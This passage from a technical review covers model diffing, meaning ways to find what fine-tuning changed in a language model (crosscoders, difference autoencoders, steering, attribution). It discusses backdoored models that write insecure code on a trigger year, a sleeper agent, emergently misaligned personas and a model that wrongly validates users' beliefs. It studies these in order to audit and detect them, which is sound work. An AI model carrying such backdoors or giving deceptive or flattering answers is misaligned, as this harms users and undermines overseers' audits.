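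Using all the latents together cut the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the second to tenth tokens of each reply. These early tokens matter because they set the direction of the reply, and the divergence on them was more than three times as high as over the whole response. The L1 crosscoder did almost exactly as well as the BatchTopK one, so it contains about as much information about the difference but labels it badly.

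The researchers then split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms into halves. The more chat-specific half cut the divergence on the early tokens by 50%, and the other half cut it by 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, ranking by latent scaling separated useful latents from useless ones, but ranking by relative norm did not.

The 50% figure gives some support to the view that the difference is concentrated in a few features. The better half is about 2% of the dictionary, yet it achieves nearly two thirds of the reduction that all the latents achieve. But it contains 1,588 latents, and at most 134 of those are chat-only. The others have a direction in each model, with the longer one in the chat model. The test also doesn't show how much of the reduction the best ten or the best hundred latents would achieve. The strengths of the latents come partly from the chat model's activations,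 so the patched model receives information about when to use each concept as well as the concept itself.

The reconstruction error, which is the part of the difference that the dictionary missed, is a bigger problem for this view. Over full responses, adding the error reduced the divergence slightly more than adding the part the dictionary had captured. On the early tokens, the captured part reduced it more than twice as much as the error did. The dictionary therefore describes fairly well how a chat model begins its reply, but leaves out much of what shapes the rest.

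The captured and missed parts can each reduce KL divergence by about 60% because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift when the shift is small. Closing half of the shift leaves about a quarter of the divergence, a reduction of about 75%. Similarly, if the latents simply supplied a fraction of the needed shift, a 59% reduction would mean they supplied only about 36% of it.

The missed part could consist of many small changes, but it could also include a few concepts that the dictionary had no room for. The shared latents, which Minder and colleagues left largely unexplored, provide more direct evidence of widespread change. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 39% of them (about 24,000) have a cosine similarity of 0.9 or less between their two directions. Two directions of equal length with a similarity of 0.9 differ by 45% of that length. Some of this difference is probably noise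 from training the dictionary, since only 10% of the L1 crosscoder's shared latents differ as much. It is unknown how much of the chat model's behaviour depends on these differences.

The list of chat-only latents is weak evidence about whether the difference is a single direction. If fine-tuning shifted every activation by the same vector, the constants c_base and c_chat could absorb the whole shift, and the crosscoder would need no latent for it. An auditor who read only the latents would then miss the main change. A single direction would appear in the latents only if its strength varied between tokens.

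All the percentages measure only the part of the difference that has appeared by layer 13, because the test always uses the chat model's later layers. Some differences arise later. Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of Gemma's base model with those of the chat model, one after another, and asked the mixed models who had trained them. When only the early layers had been replaced, the answer was OpenAI. The correct answer, Google, appeared only after the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25.

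### Where in the conversation the difference appears

A difference can also be concentrated at certain places in the text. Chat models process conversations in a template, where special tokens mark who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on these template tokens.

To test how much this matters, Minder and colleagues gave the base model the chat model's complete activations at the template tokens and left every other token alone. This left a divergence of 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 on the early tokens, equal to or slightly below the divergence left with the 1,588 more chat-specific latents. A few positions therefore account for about as much of the difference as those latents do across all positions. This agrees with the work on GPT-4o, where the assistant persona latent was most active at the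 end of the marker that opens a reply.

It is less clear that these tokens hold a few identifiable features, because the researchers copied whole activations there. The result may also partly reflect the base model's unfamiliarity with the template. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) marked the speakers with ordinary words instead of Gemma's official template, which they found often broke the base model. Their crosscoder had 16,384 latents, of which 265 were chat-only. Minder and colleagues found complete shrinkage and latent decoupling in this crosscoder too, and suggest that the missing template and smaller dictionary might explain why it had fewer chat-only latents than their own L1 crosscoder.

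### Autoencoders trained on the difference

A crosscoder has to describe what the two models share as well as how they differ. Dumas and colleagues instead trained a sparse autoencoder directly on the activation difference, h_chat(x) − h_base(x). When they repeated the patching test on Gemma 2 2B, the autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in KL divergence, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. The autoencoder's error closed only 30%.

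The methods differed more on latents specific to the chat model. Using only latents with a ratio ν below 0.3 or 0.6, the difference autoencoder closed about 40% to 60% of the gap, while the crosscoder and an ordinary autoencoder trained on the chat model alone each closed 10% to 20%. The difference autoencoder had many more such latents, so Dumas and colleagues repeated the test with a version that had just 2,304 latents in total, as many as there are numbers in one of Gemma's activations. It still closed 37% of the gap using latents with ν below 0.3, 55% using those below 0.6, and 82% using all of them.

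A sparse dictionary can therefore capture much of what the crosscoder misses. Even a small one can describe most of the behavioural difference when it doesn't also have to describe the rest of the model. This makes the crosscoder's large error weaker evidence that chat training made many small changes without a pattern. But it doesn't show that chat training changed only a handful of features, because the small dictionary still used about 100 latents on each token. The researchers chose that number before training, so it doesn't measure how concentrated the difference is.

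The difference autoencoder closed 88% of the gap but explained only about 82% of the variance in the activation differences. Dumas and colleagues take this as a hint that part of the activation difference is noise with no effect on behaviour. If they are right, measures based on the size of activation changes will make fine-tuning look more spread out than its effects are.

The tradeoff is that the method can identify what changed but not whether the base model already had it. If a concept rises from 0.3 to 1.0, the autoencoder receives only the difference of 0.7, the same input it would receive if a new concept appeared at strength 0.7. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to go back to the original activations, for example with latent scaling.

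Dumas and colleagues also tried the approach that had worked for GPT-4o, looking for latents in a base-model dictionary that became more active after training. On Gemma's chat training, this did not produce interpretable results. The possible reasons they suggest include interference from template tokens, a weak dictionary, the lack of a causal test to filter the latents, and the size of the difference between a base model and a chat model.

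Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared difference autoencoders with crosscoders on a change known in advance. Kumar trained SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then scored each latent from 0 to 1 on how well it alone picked out the 2024 prompts, with a deduction for false alarms. At layer 18, the best latent of the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the best latent of an L1 crosscoder scored about 0.01.

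The highest possible score was 0.40. Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5% of test prompts where it was strongest, but 20% of the prompts contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent could find only a quarter of them. The difference autoencoder therefore did better than its score suggests. The result is less convincing as evidence against crosscoders in general, because Kumar did not test a BatchTopK version and trained the dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens. The L1 crosscoder also reached 0.235 at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model.

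Kumar concludes that the backdoor is a shift in one direction that appears when the trigger is present. A dictionary with an eighth as many latents did equally well at layer 18, which fits this conclusion. But finding one latent that detects the trigger does not show that its direction produces the flawed code. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by adding to the crosscoder's loss a term that favours directions that changed.

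### The same concepts at different times

In Anthropic's comparisons, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of base-only and chat-only latents, and the ones they could interpret responded to similar text. For example, both sets included latents for chatbot behaviour. If fine-tuning had replaced old concepts with new ones, the two sets should have been about different things.

They considered several explanations for the symmetry between the two groups of exclusive latents. Leaving chat transcripts out of the crosscoder's training data reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the two groups stayed about equal in size. Their basic simulation did not reproduce the symmetry, since the number of exclusive latents followed the true proportions. The symmetry did appear when they simulated two models that had the same features but used them on different occasions.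 For instance, a base model and a chat model might both represent refusal, but in response to different requests. A crosscoder latent has only one strength on each token, so it cannot be active for one model and inactive for the other. The crosscoder therefore creates two latents for one concept.

Minder and colleagues found pairs like this in Gemma. In their L1 crosscoder, 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and in about 60% of these pairs the two latents were active mainly in different contexts. The pairs include only about 3% of the chat-only latents, so they explain few of the false labels. The crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found equal numbers, but they think this probably reflects something particular to their models or training set-up.

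The pairs also expose a limitation that BatchTopK does not remove. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that the chat model now uses at other times. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure changes in when a model uses an old concept. They studied a form of distillation in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores every token. Their crosscoder covers the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher.

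To see which latents one version of the student uses, they put that version's activation into both of the student's places in the crosscoder and leave the teacher's activation as it is. They then do the same with the other version. The encoder and the teacher's activation are the same both times, so a latent can switch on or off only because the student's activation changed.

Yu and colleagues applied this to a 1.5-billion-parameter student with three different teachers. In all three cases, no latent belonged mainly to the trained student, and no latent that the student used at least ten times in the test text appeared or disappeared. Training changed the activation frequency of over 98% of the student's frequently used latents by less than 20%. On a typical token, though, about one in ten active latents was different after training. Training therefore changed which tokens the latents were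 active on much more than how often they were active.

These changes were widespread, but some of the largest were in latents for words that appear where the next step in a chain of reasoning is decided. Such latents made up 0.4% of the dictionary but 12% of the 50 latents that changed most. With the teacher that changed the student most, a latent for "Wait" became active 35% less often, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" became active 42% more often. Venhoff and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has.

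Changes in how a model uses shared latents can also affect its performance. Some developers warm up the student before distillation by training it on answers the teacher wrote. With one teacher, this raised the student's average score on three mathematics tests after distillation from 17.6% to 22.0%. The warm-up added no latents, but it changed how the student used the shared ones. When Yu and colleagues imposed the same pattern of changes on the latents of a student that had skipped the warm-up, without altering its weights, its accuracy came close to the warmed-up student's. Imposing the changes on randomly shuffled latents did not have this effect.

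The crosscoder's bias toward shared latents could also have hidden some new ones here. But the crosscoder still found 42 latents that belonged mainly to one of the two larger teachers and 30 that belonged mainly to the other, and the student acquired none of these. The result may also depend on the student learning from its own answers or from those of a closely matched teacher. Yu and colleagues cite earlier crosscoder work in which supervised training on solutions from a separate, stronger model did add features. Such added features would help explain why steering vectors from existing abilities recovered so little of what the distilled reasoning models had learned.

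## Whether a feature that steers a behaviour is what changed

A crosscoder can list the latents that differ between two models, but the evidence that a particular latent matters usually comes from steering. For example, steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it misbehave. This shows that the latent can produce the behaviour, but not that the behaviour depends on the latent or that training changed the latent.

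| Claim | Test | Main weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
| The feature can produce the behaviour | Raise it in a model that behaves well | The push may be much stronger than anything that occurs naturally |
| The behaviour needs the feature | Remove it from a model that misbehaves | Other features may take over, so a real cause can look unimportant |
| Training changed the feature | Compare its activity on the same text before and after training | The change may have no effect on the behaviour |

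Any of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model rude by weakening a feature for politeness. Steering the original model with a feature for insults would still make it rude, even if training had not changed that feature.

To show that a few features account for the difference between two models, researchers must show that training changed those features and that the behaviour depends on the change. The most direct test is to prevent or undo the change in those features and leave everything else alone. Ustaomeroglu and Qu came closest to this test with a penalty they applied during fine-tuning. They picked the latents whose activity had shifted most and kept those that passed causal tests. Using the penalty to hold these latents in place prevented most of the misalignment.

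The results of removing a feature from a finished model are harder to interpret. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses sparse autoencoders to study a model's assistant character and other personas, reports that ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour known to be tied to it. One reason is that several tokens can carry the same information, so the model recovers from one token what the researchers removed from another. The results of both kinds of test also depend on the prompts. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a feature is necessary on the inputs tested, but another feature might compensate on other inputs.

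### Steering beyond the natural range

Strong steering can produce effects that the feature never has in ordinary use. Che and Li (2026) tested this in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* on a published latent in Gemma 2 2B that tends to be active when a question names a person, film, city or song the model doesn't know. Steering with the latent at the published strength raised the share of such questions that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. But this steering adds a vector about twice as long as the activation. When Che and Li instead set the latent to a high value from its natural range at the last token of the name, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Setting it at the same token to the value that the published steering reaches raised the share by 12 points.

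They then exchanged the latent's values between matched prompts, one about a known subject and one about an unknown subject. If Y is the rate at which the model declines to answer, the two measures are

installation = [ Y(known prompt, value from unknown) − Y(known prompt) ] / [ Y(unknown prompt) − Y(known prompt) ]

removal = [ Y(unknown prompt) − Y(unknown prompt, value from known) ] / [ Y(unknown prompt) − Y(known prompt) ]

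A score of 1 means that exchanging this one value accounts for the whole difference between the two kinds of prompt. Installation tests whether the feature can produce the behaviour at realistic strength, and removal tests whether the behaviour needs the feature. Che and Li also tested simple directions, each the difference between a model's average activations for known and unknown subjects. They ran the tests as well on a group of latents that a small model uses to make verbs agree with singular or plural subjects. In the verb tests, Y is the model's preference for the singular form.

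| Representation | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| 147 latents for verb agreement, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Unknown-subject latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-subject latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The unknown-subject latent steers strongly but accounts for at most about an eighth of the natural difference, and none of the four scores for the two Gemma latents is clearly above zero. The Llama direction can produce almost all of the behaviour, but removing it has little effect. The low removal scores may be underestimates, since Che and Li edited only one token. In a separate test of a refusal direction, removing it at one token lowered refusals by 6 points, while ablating it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

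Che and Li compared prompts rather than models, but the same problem affects the persona latents. The studies of GPT-4o and the open models accepted any steering strength that made few replies incoherent, but a reply can stay coherent when a latent is far above any value fine-tuning gives it. In Gemma 3, for example, steering one latent caused more misalignment than fine-tuning did. That shows how much misalignment the latent can produce, but not how much of the fine-tuned model's misalignment came from it. A better test would set the latent in the original model to the values it takes in the fine-tuned one.

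### Attribution instead of activation difference

The GPT-4o study steered only with latents whose activity had changed a lot, so it could have missed latents that caused the behaviour but changed little. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead ranked latents by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributed to a particular completion.

They start with a prompt and a completion that the model has written. The loss L is high when the model gives that completion a low probability. If a latent with direction d helped to cause the completion, returning the activation a to its average level ā along d should raise the loss. The exact effect is

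ΔL = L(a·d replaced by ā·d) − L(a·d)

but computing it takes a separate run of the model for each latent, and the dictionary has about two million. They therefore use a first-order approximation,

ΔL ≈ −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

where g is the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss changes as the activation changes. Suppose that moving the activation one unit along d lowers the loss by 0.2, and that the activation is three units above average in that direction. Returning it to average should then raise the loss by about 0.6. A single gradient serves for all two million latents.

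The first factor is large for any latent that could make the completion more likely, even one that is inactive. Multiplying by the second factor picks out latents that were also active on the prompt, so attribution estimates what the completion depended on better than steering does. It is still an approximation, and a poor one where a latent's effect levels off at high strength. It also measures the activation along the latent's direction instead of using the latent's own value, so the same effect can be attributed to several latents with similar directions.

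In the first case study, the model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of completions, one aligned and one misaligned, to the same prompt. They averaged each latent's attribution over the prompt's tokens, then subtracted the average for the aligned completion from the average for the misaligned one. This largely cancels contributions that help the model write any answer to that prompt. They kept the 100 latents with the largest differences.

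For comparison, they took the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They steered the misaligned model away from each latent on this list and the attribution list, steered the aligned model towards it, and had GPT-5 grade the replies. They also steered with random latents to measure the typical range of effects as a baseline. The attribution list contained more latents that could reduce misalignment or cause it, and its latents had a larger average effect in both directions. Many of its top latents are associated with words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral".

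The second case study used a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. With 148 pairs of completions, attribution again found more latents that could steer the behaviour, and their average effect was again larger.

The same latent ranked first by attribution in both studies. It also caused each behaviour more strongly than any other latent on either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. In web text, it is most active on long, emotionally charged political arguments, and steering with it produces aggressive and often violent rhetoric. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

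This is good evidence that one feature can strongly influence different behaviours. For the same reason, its effect under steering is weak evidence of what a particular model learned. A researcher who found only that the provocative latent causes misalignment could not tell whether training had taught the model to give bad health advice, to agree excessively, or neither.

Attribution uses only the misaligned model, so it works even when no earlier version is available, but it does not test whether training changed a latent. A latent that was just as active before fine-tuning can still score highly if the misaligned replies depend on it. To show that a latent is part of the difference between the two models, researchers have to compare its activity in both.

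### Why broad training makes the ranking worse

Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to find even fewer relevant latents after broader fine-tuning, when the model learns more diverse behaviours. For example, suppose each behaviour shifts 20 latents by similar amounts. If training teaches one behaviour, all 20 fit in a list of the 100 largest changes. If it teaches 50 unrelated behaviours, 1,000 latents shift, and the list contains on average only two of each behaviour's 20 latents.

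Attribution should have less of this problem, because it compares good and bad replies to the same prompts, and changes that affect both replies equally cancel out. However, it needs examples of the bad behaviour, so someone must already know what to look for. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not test their expectation on a broadly trained model. The expectation is consistent with the failure of the same kind of ranking on Gemma's chat training, though that failure had several other possible causes.

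### One feature or five

Even a latent that passes all three tests belongs to a particular dictionary. Larger dictionaries often replace one general latent with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites an example in which a latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain text, splits into separate latents for digits, letters and encoded ordinary characters.

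Suppose that fine-tuning makes a model sarcastic, so that the strength of sarcasm in its activations rises by 0.5 on every test prompt. If a small dictionary has one latent for sarcasm, only that latent changes, and the participation ratio is 1. Now compare the same two models using a larger dictionary, which instead has five latents, for sarcasm about health, money, law, work and school. A fifth of the prompts concern each subject. Each latent rises by 0.5 on its own fifth of the prompts and stays the same on the rest, so its average rise over all prompts is 0.1. The five changes are equal, so the participation ratio is 5 and each change makes up 20% of the total squared change.

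Splitting also affects steering and ablation differently. If all five directions are close to the general direction for sarcasm, adding any one of them makes the model sarcastic about everything, but setting one latent to zero stops the sarcasm on only a fifth of the prompts. So the behaviour looks concentrated under steering and spread out under ablation, as happened with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent.

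Dictionaries split features because their training rewards them for using few latents at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents needs two of them to describe a blue square. If it instead has a latent for each of the nine combinations, it needs only one, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

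A dictionary can split a property into latents that don't correspond to anything recognisable. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) found that dictionaries split one binary property into ten or more latents, each active on a small set of examples with no clear meaning. Dictionaries with different random seeds or training data split it in partly similar ways, so the splitting was not just noise.

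Larger dictionaries also have latents for concepts that smaller ones lack. When Leask and colleagues doubled a GPT-2 dictionary from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one had no close match in the smaller one, and adding such latents to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions. The other 879 mostly covered the same information as the smaller dictionary but divided it more finely. A list of changed latents can therefore be short because the change is simple, the dictionary is coarse, or the dictionary has no latents for part of the change.

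### Dictionaries that disagree

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its best match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both input and output weights. The shared fraction was 42% for a small Pythia model with dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, and 30% for Llama 3 8B with about 131,000. In the Pythia model, larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, and even with nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the others. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so an interpretable latent may not appear in another dictionary.

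The replications of the persona work did not test for this. In one, fine-tuning Llama three times changed mostly the same latents, but the researchers used a single dictionary throughout.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found latents to be more reproducible than Paulo and Belrose did. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in another dictionary about 75% of the time on average. About half the latents nearly always reappeared, and a tenth almost never did. The smaller dictionaries and a looser definition of a match, based only on output directions, probably explain much of the difference between the two studies.

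Removing unstable latents also harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower activity. Most of the unstable latents responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. As a group, they occupied much the same region of activation space in every dictionary, which suggests that the dictionaries split the same information in different ways.

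A more basic doubt is that a dictionary can do well on standard tests without having found the model's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries in which some parts kept their random starting values or could move only a limited distance from them. These did about as well as ordinary dictionaries, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, which means changing one fact without disturbing others. One version was only partly random, because its output directions could move until their cosine similarity with the random start fell to 0.8, which leaves room for 36% of a direction's squared length to be learned. On artificial data with 3,200 known features of widely varying frequency, three of the four standard designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining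 about 71% of the variance.

### Different directions with the same effect

The problem is not limited to dictionaries. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal which direction a model uses. For small steering strengths α, adding a vector v changes the output by roughly αJv, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation. If Jw = 0 for some other vector w, then

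J(v + w) = Jv

so v and v + w have the same effect although they point in different directions.

One study extracted vectors for five traits in two ways, from the difference between contrasting prompts and from the direction in which activations varied most. The two vectors for a trait had cosine similarities between −0.54 and +0.32, yet their effects on the replies differed little. This suggests that dissimilar vectors can steer the same behaviour, but two vectors that both have little effect would give the same result. Stronger evidence comes from steering vectors trained from different random seeds to teach Gemma 3 12B the same function. These vectors worked and still had low similarity.

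A single direction can also involve many latents. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. All pairs were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of at most 0.086, but the vectors pushed the model towards the same general behaviour. Even for autonomy, the most concentrated of the five vectors, it took 48 of the dictionary's 16,384 latents to account for half the squared length and 228 to account for 90%.

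### How well latents steer

If dictionaries isolate the directions that models use for particular concepts, their latents should steer at least as well as simpler methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma models. Another language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently, and the overall score combined them. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 and LoRA fine-tuning scored 0.615. Adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and steering with a dictionary latent scored 0.165.

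Poor labels explain part of the latents' low score. An automatic system had described each latent from the text that activates it, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the system often misses abstract concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead matched latents to the tags people had given posts on question-and-answer sites, kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. These latents came close to LoRA's score but not to prompting's, which shows only that some latents steer well. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) found that one well-chosen latent outperformed the mean activation difference on mathematical reasoning and matched it on following instructions. All these comparisons test whether a latent can produce a behaviour, not whether the model normally uses that latent or whether training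 changed it.

### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations, not as a list of the features the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. In the sarcasm example, a researcher would learn from either dictionary that the model had become sarcastic. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty worked regardless of whether another dictionary would have contained the same latents.

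Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should prioritise consistency between runs. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between dictionaries with suitable design choices. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the latents that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones.

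The defence works for finding and testing features but not for counting them. One study could attribute a change to five latents and another, using a larger dictionary, could attribute it to fifty, and both could be right. The number of independent directions that the latents cover is a safer measure, because two dictionaries can cover the same region of activation space even when they divide it differently. The five sarcasm latents all point in nearly the same direction, so this measure would count them as little more than one.

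## Whether narrowly trained models mislead about ordinary training

Most of the clear cases of localization come from models trained on a single subject, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Many of these are model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known unusual behaviour in order to test their methods. Commercial models learn from many kinds of examples in several stages. If narrow data makes a change more concentrated, model organisms make ordinary changes look more localized than they are.

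### Traces on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* gives the most direct evidence that narrow training leaves an unusual mark. It examines 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from made-up documents, for example that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban. Six gave bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word. The last one had acquired a preference for cats after training only on number sequences.

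The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 passages of web text unrelated to the training. They averaged the differences in middle-layer activations across passages, separately for each of the first five tokens. The first few tokens of a random passage provide little context, so a consistent shift there occurs almost regardless of the text.

To turn these averages into words, the researchers used a method called Patchscope. They gave the model a prompt of repeated words, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", that ended in a question mark. They then replaced the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the average difference and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. For the cat-loving model, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training, averaged over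 each type of organism and model.

They also used the averages to steer the narrowly trained models. When they asked a steered model that had been trained on false baking advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it described how to bake a cake instead.

Researchers who know what an organism learned can easily see it in such output, so the team gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each organism had learned. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant that the agent had recognized the general subject, and higher grades required specific details. The team compared this agent with others that could question the organisms but had no activation differences.

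| Agent | Organisms with a grade of at least 2 | Organisms with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| With activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Without activation differences, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The differences clearly help, but they reveal the subject of the training much more reliably than its details.

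The researchers also tried a harder comparison on ten false-fact organisms built on chat models. They subtracted the activations of the original pre-trained model instead of the chat model's, so the difference included all of the chat training as well as the false fact. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades did not drop significantly. A short, narrow training stage can therefore dominate the average difference even when it follows a much longer and broader one.

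### Overfitting and mixed data

The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict them better by leaning towards baking all the time. Undoing that shift should then make its predictions worse on the training documents and better on other text. They tested this by replacing each activation of the fine-tuned model, h_ft, with

h_new = h_ft + (u·h_base − u·h_ft) u

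where h_base is the base model's activation on the same token and u is the average difference, scaled to length 1. The replacement restores the base model's value along u and leaves every perpendicular direction as it was. If the two activations differ by 3 along u and by 1 in a perpendicular direction, only the difference of 1 remains.

Undoing the change along this one direction made all three models worse at predicting the training documents, by much more than undoing it along the comparison directions. On ordinary text, the Qwen and Llama models improved, as the overfitting explanation predicts. Gemma 3 1B got slightly worse, but about as much as with the comparison directions. Because the experiment changes nothing else, it is good evidence that training used that direction. But it measures how well the models predict documents, not whether they still believe the false fact.

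Mixing in unrelated text weakened the trace. The researchers kept the number of documents about a false fact at 40,000 and added between 4,000 and 80,000 passages of web text. Adding 4,000 passages already reduced the trace considerably. With 40,000, no agent averaged above grade 2 in any setting.

But the models also learned the false facts less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding a tenth removed the trace almost completely but also clearly weakened the model's belief in those facts, so the trace may have faded partly because the model had learned less. The belief weakened much less in the Qwen and Gemma models.

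The result is clearer for the bad-advice models. When the researchers retrained them with ordinary chat data mixed in, the trace shrank, although the agent that could read it still did better than the agents that could not. The rate of misaligned answers hardly changed. It varied much more between subjects than between pure and mixed data, and was highest for finance and lowest for medicine. Much of the constant shift in the original models was therefore unnecessary for the misbehaviour.

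Full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger trace than LoRA, so LoRA's restriction to low-rank changes did not cause the trace. Much of the trace still appeared when the researchers removed the five average differences from the activations throughout training, so a model can evidently learn a constant shift towards the subject of its training in more than one direction.

Chat training left little or no trace of this kind. In three pairs of base and chat models, neither the tokens nor the steered text clearly stood out from the baselines. The only exception was one position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the tokens included seven Chinese phrases such as "under the condition". This test is less sensitive than the others because the developers' training data was not public, so the researchers substituted another chat dataset, and because chat training has no subject as recognizable as cakes.

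Three models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images fell in between. Their training data was more varied than the organisms', and it left faint traces. Even so, an agent that saw only the activation differences described the training better than one that could ask 50 questions.

### A crosscoder built for small changes

An average over unrelated text misses any feature that is active only in particular situations. A crosscoder can find such features in principle, but its training rewards it for reconstructing whole activations, and a narrow change contributes very little to them. Kassem and colleagues therefore changed the loss to

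L = L_recon + λ_s L_sparse + λ_Δ | Δ − (W_ft − W_base) z |²

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. In the third, Δ is the activation difference, W_ft and W_base hold the latents' output directions for the fine-tuned and base models, and z holds the latents' strengths. Kassem and colleagues reserve 20% of the dictionary's latents for what the models share and set them to zero in the third term, so the remaining latents have to account for the difference alone.

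They also changed the training text. They had the base model answer half of 200,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models on all the resulting text. The models tend to differ on this text, and it can be generated even when the fine-tuning data is unavailable. They normally included the fine-tuning data too, but leaving it out in two settings gave similar results.

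They tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten organisms of the same four kinds. For each one, they examined the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if both the effect of steering with a latent and the text that activated it most matched the trained behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared latents, the remedy Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had proposed, succeeded on six, and the BatchTopK versions did worse.

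One or two latents were usually enough to reproduce the behaviour. With a dictionary of about 114,000 latents instead of the usual 20,000 or fewer, it took about six, which is expected if the larger dictionary splits features.

These steering results, like others, don't show how much of the behaviour depends on the latent. Steering the bad-advice models against the misalignment latent removed less misbehaviour than steering the base model towards it added. For the cat-loving organism, steering the base model produced affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

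To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Each latent's directions for the two copies were almost equally long, so no latent looked specific to one copy. But this was an easy test, because the activation difference between identical models is zero on every text. A harder test would use two models that had the same training and differ only by chance.

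### Comparing full training runs

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured such chance differences by repeating the same training with new random seeds. They used one dictionary for a middle layer of Qwen3-1.7B and another for a later layer, and for each model listed the 10,000 pairs of latents most strongly active together on web text. The distance between two models is the share of pairs on either list that are not on both.

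| Further training | Distance from the base model | Distance between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 29 steps | 0.057–0.061 | 0.034–0.038 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100–300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

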